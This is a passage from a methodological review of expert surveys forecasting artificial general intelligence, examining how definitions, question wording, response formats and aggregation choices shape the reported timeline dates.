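# Surveys about artificial general intelligence and what they show about respondents' reasoning

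## What surveys about AGI ask and what an answer records

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of cognitive work, unlike systems that do one job, such as transcribing speech or ranking search results. There is no agreed test for AGI, and survey designers define it differently or not at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the text of this review for the research organisation RAND, and people checked it. The review describes expert surveys as one way to forecast when AGI will arrive, alongside prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and models that project from trends in computing power.

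In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent an early questionnaire of this kind to four groups of experts, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The 170 experts who replied gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human professions.

### Who answers, and in what form

Most respondents to the larger surveys are AI researchers found through their publications. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (here the AI Impacts survey) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), went to some 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of six leading venues. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes that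 edition as a rerun of the two earlier ones, with nearly identical questions. A team at University College London (UCL) sampled a wider group for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). It chose people who had written AI papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, and so reached people who apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its own community while preparing a report on the future of AI research. About a fifth of the replies that AAAI (2025) summarises came from students.

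Other projects choose their respondents differently. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, asked several hundred technology experts and analysts about AI in 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same group of AI experts, superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the American public. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth wave, which included a question on when AGI will arrive.

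| Survey | Date | People asked | Respondents | Form of the answers | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 edition | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | Years, probabilities, points on a scale | A few write-in items only |
| Elon University canvassing | Autumn 2023 | Technology experts and analysts | 328, of whom 231 on AGI | Choice among fixed options | None on AGI |
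| UCL survey | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 analysed | Agree–disagree scales, lists of options | One open question, on worries about AI |
| AAAI survey | Published March 2025 | The association's community | 475 | Scales, lists of options | Some free-text comments |
| LEAP | Monthly waves since June 2025 | AI experts, superforecasters, US public | Over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 public | Probabilities, quantities, dates | Yes, with the forecasts |

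The total number of respondents overstates how many people contributed to any single result. The AI Impacts survey gives each participant a random selection of its questions to keep the task short. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its date for HLMI is based on 1,714 answers. It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, and its date for FAOL is based on 774 answers. AAAI let respondents choose their topics, and slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, while 31 percent answered those on AI with a physical body.

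Survey designers also want different things from their respondents. Grace and colleagues want forecasts, though they concede that their respondents, who are experts in AI research, may have no special skill at forecasting. O'Donovan and colleagues reject the idea that researchers have special knowledge of the future, and asked mainly for their opinions and worries. So the answer to a question about AGI can be a year, a probability, or a degree of agreement with a statement.

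A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 100 percent expressing how likely the forecaster thinks an event is, usually by a stated date. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. It suits questions about dates because a few people name years centuries away, which pulls the average later. For example, if five respondents say 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500, the median is 2040 and the average is 2133. Random assignment to question versions means that chance decides which wording each person sees, so a gap between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the wording.

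In the AI Impacts survey, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for HLMI. To get a single year, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves, and take the year when the averaged curve reaches 50 percent. People often call this year the median, but it is the median of the averaged curve and need not match the answer of the middle respondent or of any other respondent.

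### From question to answer

Survey methodologists have a standard account of how people answer questions, which Roger Tourangeau set out in the 1980s in a paper in *Background Papers*, by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues. A respondent has to understand the question, recall relevant information, make a judgement if one is called for, and choose a response. Each step can go wrong. Tourangeau gives the example of asking whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. One person might take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the last, another might remember two similar visits as one, a third might misdate the visit, and a fourth might remember everything but leave the visit out because it is embarrassing.

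The order of these steps is not fixed. Tourangeau notes that people sometimes settle on an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. There is also little direct evidence that respondents go through the steps in sequence, so the account is more useful for identifying where errors can enter than for describing how people think. Three decades later, Tourangeau (2018) judged in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* that the account still generated useful research but needed supplements covering motivation and social pressure, because some respondents stop at the first acceptable answer and some treat the questionnaire as a conversation and try to work out what the other party wants.

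Unlike questions about doctor's visits, questions about opinions and forecasts often can't be answered by recalling a stored fact. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, adapted the four steps to attitude questions, and their version fits AGI questions well. Half the respondents to the HLMI item in the AI Impacts survey received one such question: how many years until there is an even chance that HLMI is feasible?

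Respondents first have to understand the question. When they read "every task", they may not think of plumbing or surgery. The definition includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", as does the companion question about occupations. Yet after testing their questions, Grace and colleagues thought some people might have read the occupations question as being partly about adoption. When an item has no definition, as with the UCL survey's statement that AGI is inevitable, respondents have to supply their own, and they may base it on whatever is nearby on the page.

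Tourangeau and Rasinski showed how strong that pull can be with an item on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure measure before the US Congress. When a block of questions about inflation came immediately before the item, 27.5 percent of respondents favoured the bill, compared with 12.5 percent after neutral questions. Support did not rise this way when the same inflation questions were scattered through the questionnaire. Some people who answered the block apparently took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the item itself made clear what it was about. AI researchers know far more about AI than those respondents knew about the bill, so the effect may well be smaller for them, but it could still occur when a survey leaves "AGI" undefined.

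Next the respondent has to recall some of what they know about AI. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe recall as a kind of sampling that favours whatever is easiest to remember. That may be last week's product launch or this morning's failed experiment, and it may not be what the person would consider most important on reflection. Müller and Bostrom tried to use this by first asking which research approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. They hoped respondents would think about what it involves before saying when to expect it.

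In the judgement stage, as Tourangeau and Rasinski describe it, the respondent turns these fragments into a view about time by placing each consideration on a common scale, weighting it and combining the results, perhaps by something like averaging. A researcher who has argued about AI timelines for years may skip this stage and give a number settled on long ago. Someone who has never thought about the matter has to work out a number on the spot, but enters it in the same box.

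Respondents' last step is to put their judgement into the form the question requires. In the 2023 survey, some participants entered a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023 to correct the answer. Others wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team recorded as 100 million years. And 196 people gave a milestone a lower probability of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is inconsistent, so the team removed those answers. People may also adjust an answer to agree with earlier ones or to sound respectable, but the data don't show when this happens.

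Tourangeau and Rasinski conclude that because respondents produce their answers on the spot, a person's answers can vary from one occasion to the next even if the underlying attitude doesn't change. This matters for every survey in the table.

### Answer, belief, reasons and truth

People discussing AGI surveys often conflate four things: what a respondent answered, what they believed, why they believed it, and what will happen. Any one of these can change while the other three stay the same. Suppose a respondent named Mira, who works on machine translation, answers "20 years" to the HLMI question above.

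Mira took "every task" to mean work done at a desk. If she had also thought of roofing and nursing, she would have written 35. Her answer would have changed even though she had the same expectations about what machines will be able to do in each coming decade, and the same reasons for them.

Mira could give the same even-odds answer of 20 years with very different degrees of confidence. She may be almost certain that HLMI will arrive between 15 and 25 years from now, or she may trust the same evidence much less and think anything from 5 to 200 years possible. The AI Impacts survey captures some of this difference by also asking when respondents think the probability will reach 10 and 90 percent. An agreement scale records even less than the even-odds question, since a person who expects AGI next year and a person who expects it in three centuries can both agree that it is inevitable.

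The truth is the easiest of the four to separate from the other three. HLMI may become feasible in 8 years, in 80 or never, and Mira's answer, belief and reasons on the day of the survey do not depend on which. One outcome would not even show that she forecast badly, since a person who gives even odds to HLMI arriving within 20 years gives the same odds to its not arriving by then. It also would not show how carefully she reasoned, because careful reasoning does not guarantee a correct forecast and a careless guess can be right by chance.

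Mira could have reached 20 years in several ways. She might have extended the growth of computing power, repeated the view of two senior colleagues whose judgement she respects, or concluded that present methods will fail and that finding and developing a replacement will take about two decades. Her answer is "20" in each case, and her belief about timing can be identical in every detail. But if someone asked whether today's approach is enough, she would say yes if she had extended the computing trend and no if she expected present methods to fail. News that the trend had stalled should change her estimate a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

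Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much concern each of eleven AI-related scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. They acknowledge that their results cannot show whether a respondent rated a scenario highly because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or for both reasons.

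## What respondents take "AGI" to mean

The AI Impacts survey shows how much a definition can change respondents' answers. It randomly assigns them one of two questions about human-level AI, either on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or on full automation of labor (FAOL), so a large gap between the two groups' dates must come from the questions.

### Two wordings and their dates

The HLMI question describes a point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore anything "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted onto a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. It also asks them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

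The question about full automation of labour (FAOL) comes at the end of a block about jobs. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines meet the same standard for it, with the same instructions about juries and feasibility. Respondents first give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then name an existing job they expect to be among the last to become fully automatable, and date that too. The final question is about FAOL, the point "when all occupations are fully automatable". The block does not include an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed.

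Grace and colleagues report these years for a 50 percent chance:

| Edition | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date 69 years later, a much larger change than the 13 years by which about fourteen months of news, including the launch of ChatGPT, brought the HLMI date forward between the last two editions. The choice of question also affects the trend. Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys as showing a consistent shift towards earlier estimates, but the figures they give from the AI Impacts survey are all for HLMI. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it came forward by 48. AI Impacts' announcement of the 2022 results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*,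 led with the HLMI date but openly warned that this was "biasedly not including data" from the similar question about occupations.

Results from the survey's 2024 edition are now out, though AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed them as coming soon in October 2025. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates have moved earlier again. It gives no year for HLMI or FAOL.

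### Why the order of the dates is odd

If an occupation is a set of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and HLMI cannot arrive before FAOL. For any year t, the chance of FAOL by then should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

Respondents instead expected full automation of labor (FAOL) to come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the 2023 results, HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, while FAOL has a 10 percent chance by 2037 and doesn't reach 50 percent until 2116. No respondent gave dates for both, so the conflict appears only when the two groups' answers are compared.

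One reply is that a job is more than its tasks, since a hospital manager, for example, also has to decide what to do next, notice when a plan is failing and coordinate a dozen people. This reply works only for someone who takes a task to be something short and self-contained, like translating a page or folding a shirt. Taken literally, "every task" includes deciding, noticing and coordinating, because workers do those things too. The FAOL question even refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines would carry out. Grace and colleagues allow that participants may see the two milestones as less closely connected than they look.

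Respondents to the same survey seem not to have taken "every task" literally. The survey also asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Grace and colleagues report even odds of that within 27 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI. But AI can't sensibly be expected to do every task before it can do one of the hardest. Different people answered the two questions, and only about 250 answered the one about mathematics, so the three-year difference could be noise. Even so, the forecast for every task should be well after the forecast for any single difficult task, and it isn't. Many respondents probably answered from a general impression of very capable AI, without considering which task AI would take longest to manage.

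### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. Their January 2024 preprint suggests four specific possible causes: the sentence about disruption, the occupation questions that come first, physical work, and adoption. The October 2025 journal version keeps only the first two. Other results from the survey allow a rough test of each.

In the disruption sentence, HLMI respondents are asked to set aside wars, economic collapse and anything else that would badly set back science. People answering about occupations may have counted such events, which would make their dates later. A straight line between the HLMI figures of 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047 passes through 30 percent in 2037, the year in which FAOL reaches 10 percent. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to expect it to stop the technology in two thirds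 of the futures where it would otherwise be ready by 2037. Some respondents may expect that, but it seems unlikely that the average AI researcher does. The disruption sentence could still account for part of the gap.

The occupation questions are a stronger candidate. Someone who has just named a job they expect to be among the last automated, and put that 80 years away, would obviously contradict themselves by then giving 40 years for all jobs. HLMI respondents never have to name the hardest task. If people draw on whatever is easiest to recall, as Tourangeau and Rasinski hold, then the occupation questions make respondents think of the job hardest to automate just before the question that depends on it. This also fits the odd result on mathematics, where people thinking about one hard task gave a later date than people thinking about all tasks.

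The survey's results give little support to the idea that people think of desk work when asked about "tasks", as Mira did in the example above, but of roofers and nurses when asked about "occupations". Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that respondents expected to be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sport and media with 39. Healthcare involves a good deal of manual work, but if respondents saw robotics as the main obstacle, building and repair trades should have been near the top. Respondents to the separate task questions also gave 17 years for installing the wiring in a new house, less than the 19 years they gave for researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper. AI researchers may overrate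 how hard their own work is to automate, but physical work would still be only a minor part of the explanation.

Respondents may have estimated adoption, meaning when machines will actually have taken over the jobs, rather than feasibility. The name "full automation of labour" encourages this reading because it sounds like an event in the economy, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine. The layout may also contribute, since the instruction to think about feasibility appears with the definition of a fully automatable occupation, before the questions on particular jobs, and is not repeated in the final item on full automation of labour as AI Impacts prints it. The survey did not measure how many respondents misread the question this way.

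Of the four explanations, the search for the hardest job fits the evidence best, and existing data can test adoption least. The survey could not have distinguished between them because its two questionnaires differ in several ways at once. An experiment could vary each difference independently. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, would get a question about "tasks" and the rest one about "occupations". In four separate random assignments, half would see the sentence about disruption, half would first give dates for four examples and name the hardest one, half would read that physical work counts, and half would see the feasibility instruction again just above the answer box. Combining these five variations would produce 32 questionnaires.

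Each comparison can use every respondent, despite the number of groups. The HLMI and FAOL questions received 2,488 answers in total in 2023, so about 1,244 people would see the disruption sentence and 1,244 would not, with all the other differences balanced across the two halves. If the search for the hardest case explains the gap, HLMI dates should become much later when respondents first have to name the task that machines will find hardest. If disruption explains it, adding the sentence to the FAOL question should make its dates earlier. Any remaining gap between "tasks" and "occupations" would come from the words themselves. It would also be worth asking another group both questions together to see whether they think the questions describe the same event.

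For now, anyone using the results has to decide how to handle two dates. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combines the answers on tasks and occupations into one forecast, with a 20 percent chance that all of them will be automated by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He advises against quoting a single median year. The 55-year range represents the answers more fairly than "2047" does, and it avoids ignoring the question that produced the later date. But pooling makes most sense if both groups had the same event in mind. The combined range would describe neither group's forecast if one group dated clever software and the other dated an economy without human workers.

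### When the survey leaves the term open

The UCL survey did not define AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that AGI "is inevitable", and 51 percent agreed or strongly agreed, 24 percent disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 25 percent chose neither. The team notes that researchers dispute the term and that the answers depend on how each respondent perceives it.

Respondents who agree think AGI is inevitable as they define it, so the total combines answers about different things. Suppose 60 percent of respondents take AGI to mean software that can do most office work, and three quarters of them think it is inevitable. The other 40 percent take it to mean a machine that understands the world as people do, and 15 percent of them think that is inevitable. Overall agreement is then 45 percent plus 6 percent, or 51 percent. The total would also be 51 percent if all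 respondents had the same machine in mind and were split almost evenly on whether it is inevitable. In the first case, most of the disagreement is about vocabulary, and two researchers with identical expectations for the next thirty years could give opposite answers.

"Inevitable" is equally ambiguous. It might mean that people will eventually build AGI because it is possible, or that nobody could stop it even if governments tried. A researcher who gives AGI a 90 percent chance but thinks a treaty could prevent it could reasonably disagree with the statement, so O'Donovan and colleagues' term "AGI non-believers" is misleading. The quarter who neither agreed nor disagreed are even harder to interpret. They may be undecided, or they may think the statement has no clear meaning until someone defines the term.

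The answers correlate with other opinions. Respondents who think AGI is inevitable are much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. When asked what one thing most worries them about AI, 5 percent of them named existential risk or alignment (whether AI systems follow human values and stay under control), compared with 1 percent of the other respondents. Only 2 percent of them named hype, compared with 10 percent of the others. The answers therefore reflect a real difference in outlook, but it is unclear what that difference is. People who doubt that AGI is coming would naturally see a lot of hype. But someone who dislikes "AGI" as a marketing term might also disagree with any statement that contains it, whatever they expect machines to do.

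A definition would have helped, but it would not have settled what respondents meant by "AGI". Respondents to the AI Impacts survey had definitions that match almost word for word and still gave dates 69 years apart. The AAAI survey's phrase "scaling up current AI approaches" is also open to interpretation, because respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as a current approach.

### What the descriptions leave out

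Most descriptions of future AI do not specify how often a machine must succeed. "Can accomplish" could mean that it has succeeded once in a demonstration, or that a customer could depend on it every day. The difference grows when tasks follow one another. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time, if errors are independent and nothing corrects them. This may also help explain the gap between tasks and occupations, since a respondent could picture a machine doing each task but be much less sure that it could do the whole job reliably. Strictly, requiring a machine to do every task "better" than human workers rules out unreliable machines, because a less reliable worker is a worse one, but respondents may well think of the quality of a machine's best work.

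"Better than human workers" also doesn't specify which workers. A system might translate better than most bilingual people but worse than a good professional. The AI Impacts survey is more exact in its questions about single tasks, which compare machines with a fluent amateur for one translation task, novices for one set of video games and a professional game tester for another. The HLMI question has no such detail. Other definitions set a lower standard by not requiring machines to do everything. Müller and Bostrom asked about most human professions, a standard a machine could meet decades before it could do the hardest tenth of jobs.

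Lists of examples cause a different problem, because respondents have to guess whether every item is required. LEAP asked its panel about a scenario of "rapid" progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* summarises this as a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days and weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. One respondent might think all four things have to happen, while another might take them as illustrations of a general level and count a world with the cures and the software but only mediocre novels.

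The two readings can produce very different probabilities. If a respondent gives each of the four feats an independent 50 percent chance, the chance that all four happen is about 6 percent, and the chance that at least one happens is about 94 percent. The feats would tend to arrive together, which brings the two figures closer, and few people would accept a single feat as enough. But a respondent who treats the list as a sketch can give the scenario a higher probability than its least likely item, while one who requires the whole list cannot. How often the AI must succeed also matters here, since one prize-worthy novel picked from ten thousand attempts is a much smaller achievement than a steady supply.

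The AI Impacts definitions give only one example of an advantage that comes from being human, acceptance onto a jury, and respondents have to work out how far the exception extends. Some will also exclude priests, athletes, nannies and elected politicians. Others will exclude only jurors and conclude that full automation has to wait until congregations accept machines as priests, which they may think will never happen. The ambiguity probably matters more for occupations than for tasks, because a respondent who goes through a list of jobs will soon reach one in which being human is most of what matters.

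## How the response format changes the number people give

Even respondents who agree on exactly what HLMI is have to put their forecast in some form, and the AI Impacts survey uses two.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The survey randomly assigns each respondent one of two formats for the whole questionnaire. In the fixed-years format, respondents estimate the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent.

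A consistent forecaster should give the same forecast in either format. A forecast of this kind is a probability curve that starts near zero and rises over time, and both formats ask for three points on it. Someone who answers "20 years" when asked for the 50 percent date should answer "50 percent" when asked about 20 years. If respondents are randomly assigned to a format, the two groups' answers should trace roughly the same curve.

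They trace different ones. Adamczewski tabulated the raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting, and found these medians:

| Format | What the survey supplies | Median answers, HLMI | Median answers, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Fixed years | 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for FAOL) | 10%, 30% and 50% | 0%, 2% and 10% |

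The fixed-probabilities group gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 20 years, while the fixed-years group gave 30 percent. The fixed-years group reached 50 percent only at 40 years, where linear interpolation between the other group's last two answers gives 77 percent. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and put the 50 percent point at 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years for the fixed-years group. Counting from 2023, those points fall in 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

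The response format has the same effect on forecasts for a single occupation. In the fixed-years group, the median respondent gives a 50 percent chance that machines will be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. About 85 percent of the fixed-probabilities group say the chance will reach 50 percent in 2043 or earlier.

Anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to the number one starts from, could produce a gap in this direction. Someone asked for a date may start from today and move forward until the date seems late enough, and if they stop too soon, the date is too early. Someone asked for a probability may instead start from zero and move up. Stopping too soon then makes the probability too low, which amounts to a later forecast.

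Asking when the chance will reach 90 percent also implies that it eventually will, so a sceptic has to write "never" to reject the premise. With fixed years, a sceptic can enter 0, and at least 15 percent of the fixed-years group did so for FAOL even at 50 years. An experiment could test the anchoring explanation by offering some respondents 20, 50 and 100 years instead of 10, 20 and 40. If the answer for 20 years changed, the other dates would be influencing it.

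The format affects the level of a forecast more than its trend. Grace and colleagues compared only the fixed-probabilities answers from 2022 and 2023 and still found that the HLMI date had moved significantly earlier. Even the fixed-years group's 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. A survey that keeps the same format can therefore detect a shift in opinion even when the date is doubtful.

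### Percentages and odds

Grace and colleagues cite a far more extreme case. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated threats to humanity. It also asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. The graduates' median estimates were a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI.

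In a follow-up reported in 2023, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten probabilities for comparison, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first median had been 5 percent, or 1 in 20, so it became 750,000 times smaller, and the second became 600,000 times smaller.

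The follow-up changed both the unit and the examples, so it can't show which of them mattered. Either could have anchored the answers. People asked for a percentage tend to think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the smallest of those above zero is 1 in 100. A list that includes 1 in 10 million brings to mind odds of one in millions, and both new medians are close to that example. The lower figures may therefore also be biased. To separate the two effects, a survey could ask one group for percentages after telling them that death by lightning has a 0.0003 percent chance, and another group for odds after showing them only everyday examples, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die.

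People struggle to judge very small probabilities in any response format. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris (2023) says that people mostly treat a tiny chance as zero, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. A survey question asks them to do just that. Morris also asks whether forecasters can tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, a thousandfold difference that most people never have to consider. The institute planned to find out by checking whether forecasters' judgements of tiny chances contradict one another, and by testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. It was also considering asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as a lightning strike, which would not require a number.

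This problem affects AGI forecasts less, because most of them fall in the range where percentages work well. The exception is the early end of the curve, where a respondent who enters 0 percent for full automation of labor within ten years might mean 1 in 300 or 1 in a billion.

The experiment has also led to an objection to the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents give a median probability of 5 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. The objection is that people who are not used to probabilities may write "5 percent" when they mean "very unlikely", and that 0.01 percent or something far smaller would better express their view. Katja Grace, who has led every edition of the survey, argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone whose real guess is 0.0001 percent and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent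 or 50 percent, and those answers would have to stand for tiny probabilities as well. If only the 5 percent answers did, the true answers would include many above 10 percent and oddly few around 5.

Those two arguments count against the idea that people round a tiny number up. They are weaker against anchoring, which could raise everyone's answers and still leave them spread out. The college graduates' answers also weaken the first argument, since their median for extinction from all causes was 5 percent too, and people from the same sample later answered 1 in 15 million.

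Grace notes that she knows of only one study that has observed the effect, and that even if it is real, the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. She would also expect people who think harder about AI risk to come across comparisons with other rare events and lower their estimates, but respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines reported similar or somewhat higher probabilities. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who find a risk alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

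The objection remains unproven for AI researchers, who have more quantitative training than the average graduate. The survey's three versions of its extinction question give medians of 5 or 10 percent, but they describe the event differently and use the same unit for the answer, so their agreement doesn't show whether the unit affects researchers' estimates. Giving a random half of the researchers the 1-in-X version would test this directly.

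### The same forecasters, asked twice

Tournament participants had far more time to think than people filling in a questionnaire. They spent four months forecasting, arguing in teams and writing out their reasons, with rewards for accuracy and persuasiveness. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. We might expect people with such settled views to give steady answers about AGI.

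Hadshar, who analysed the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, compares those forecasts with the answers participants gave in a later survey, between November 2022 and February 2023. The tournament columns below cover only people who also answered that survey.

| Group | Tournament: AGI by 2050 | Tournament: AGI by 2100 | Later survey: AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 21% (26–31 people) | 75% | 13% (78 people) |
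| All experts | 45.5% (12–14 people) | 86% | 25% (59 people) |

Both groups' median estimates were lower for AGI by 2070 than for AGI by 2050, although AGI can't be less likely by the later date. The questions described slightly different events. In the tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The later survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. It also offered no rewards and involved no teamwork, and many of its respondents had skipped the tournament's AGI question. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, early in the survey period, but if that affected the estimates, it should have raised them.

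One question, worded the same on both occasions, helps to narrow this down. It asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any single year by 2100. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75 percent in the tournament and 3 percent afterwards, so the loss of rewards and teamwork seems to have made little difference to them. Their lower AGI figure probably comes from the new question. The experts' median fell from 16.9 to 10 percent, but only ten of them had answered in the tournament, so a change in who answered could explain the drop.

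The tournament also used the fixed-probabilities format to ask when an AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. Forecasters gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of this happening. The median answer was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. The AGI question used fixed years, and a straight line between the probabilities for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50 percent in about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. As in the AI Impacts survey, the fixed-years format gave later dates, but the four tests are probably easier to pass than AGI is to reach, which would also make the AGI dates later.

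### From thousands of answers to one year

A headline such as "50 percent by 2047" also depends on what analysts do with the answers once they have them. The smooth curves that Grace and colleagues fit to respondents' answers are gamma distributions, a family with two adjustable numbers. The fitting procedure chooses the pair that makes the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible in total. Each person then has a probability for every year, whichever format they answered in. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that HLMI arrives within t years, and so on up to the nth respondent, the combined forecast is the average:

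F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Suppose there are three respondents. Ana gives a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI within 5, 10 and 15 years. Ben gives the same chances for 10, 30 and 50 years, and Chloe for 100, 200 and 300. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person's curve below runs in straight lines from zero today through the three points and continues to 100 percent.

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
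|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 20% | 10% |
| 15 | 90% | 20% | 1.5% | 37% | 20% |
| 30 | 100% | 50% | 3% | 51% | 50% |
| 45 | 100% | 80% | 4.5% | 62% | 80% |
| 175 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The mean probability reaches 50 percent after about 29 years and the median after 30, so the choice between them hardly affects the usual headline figure here. It affects the 20 and 80 percent dates much more. The mean reaches 20 percent after 10 years, because Ana's answers alone raise it, while the median takes 15. The median reaches 80 percent after 45 years, but the mean takes 175, because Chloe's answers hold it down. Averaging the three people's own 50 percent dates would give 80 years, which none of them gave.

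Averaging the dates in the real data would give a useless result. The mean time until a 50 percent chance is 1,310 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about 784,000 years for full automation of labor (FAOL). A few of the 100-million-year entries that stand for "never" would be enough to produce the larger figure.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much these choices matter. A gamma curve can pass through any two of a person's points but usually not all three, and he found that more than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Yet the combined forecast barely changed when he used curves that match all three points exactly.

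Replacing the mean with the median had a large effect. As in the example, the median gives later dates at low probabilities and earlier dates at high ones. Under the original method, the chance of FAOL does not reach 80 percent until 2843, because a minority who think it very unlikely keep the average low. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL answers cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average in the middle describes hardly anyone's view. Opinion on HLMI is less divided.

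Adamczewski prefers the median, partly because it gives the same curve whether an analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and he considers the mean a reasonable option.

He also considers the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1 percent and 10 percent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2 percent. If the first person says 0.1 percent instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05 percent, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0 percent. The geometric mean would be better if people meant their tiny numbers exactly, but the experiment with odds gives reason to doubt that they do. He also could not apply it directly to the survey, because so many of the fitted curves sit at practically 0 or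 100 percent, and a single 0 makes the whole result 0.

### Whether respondents have a number in mind

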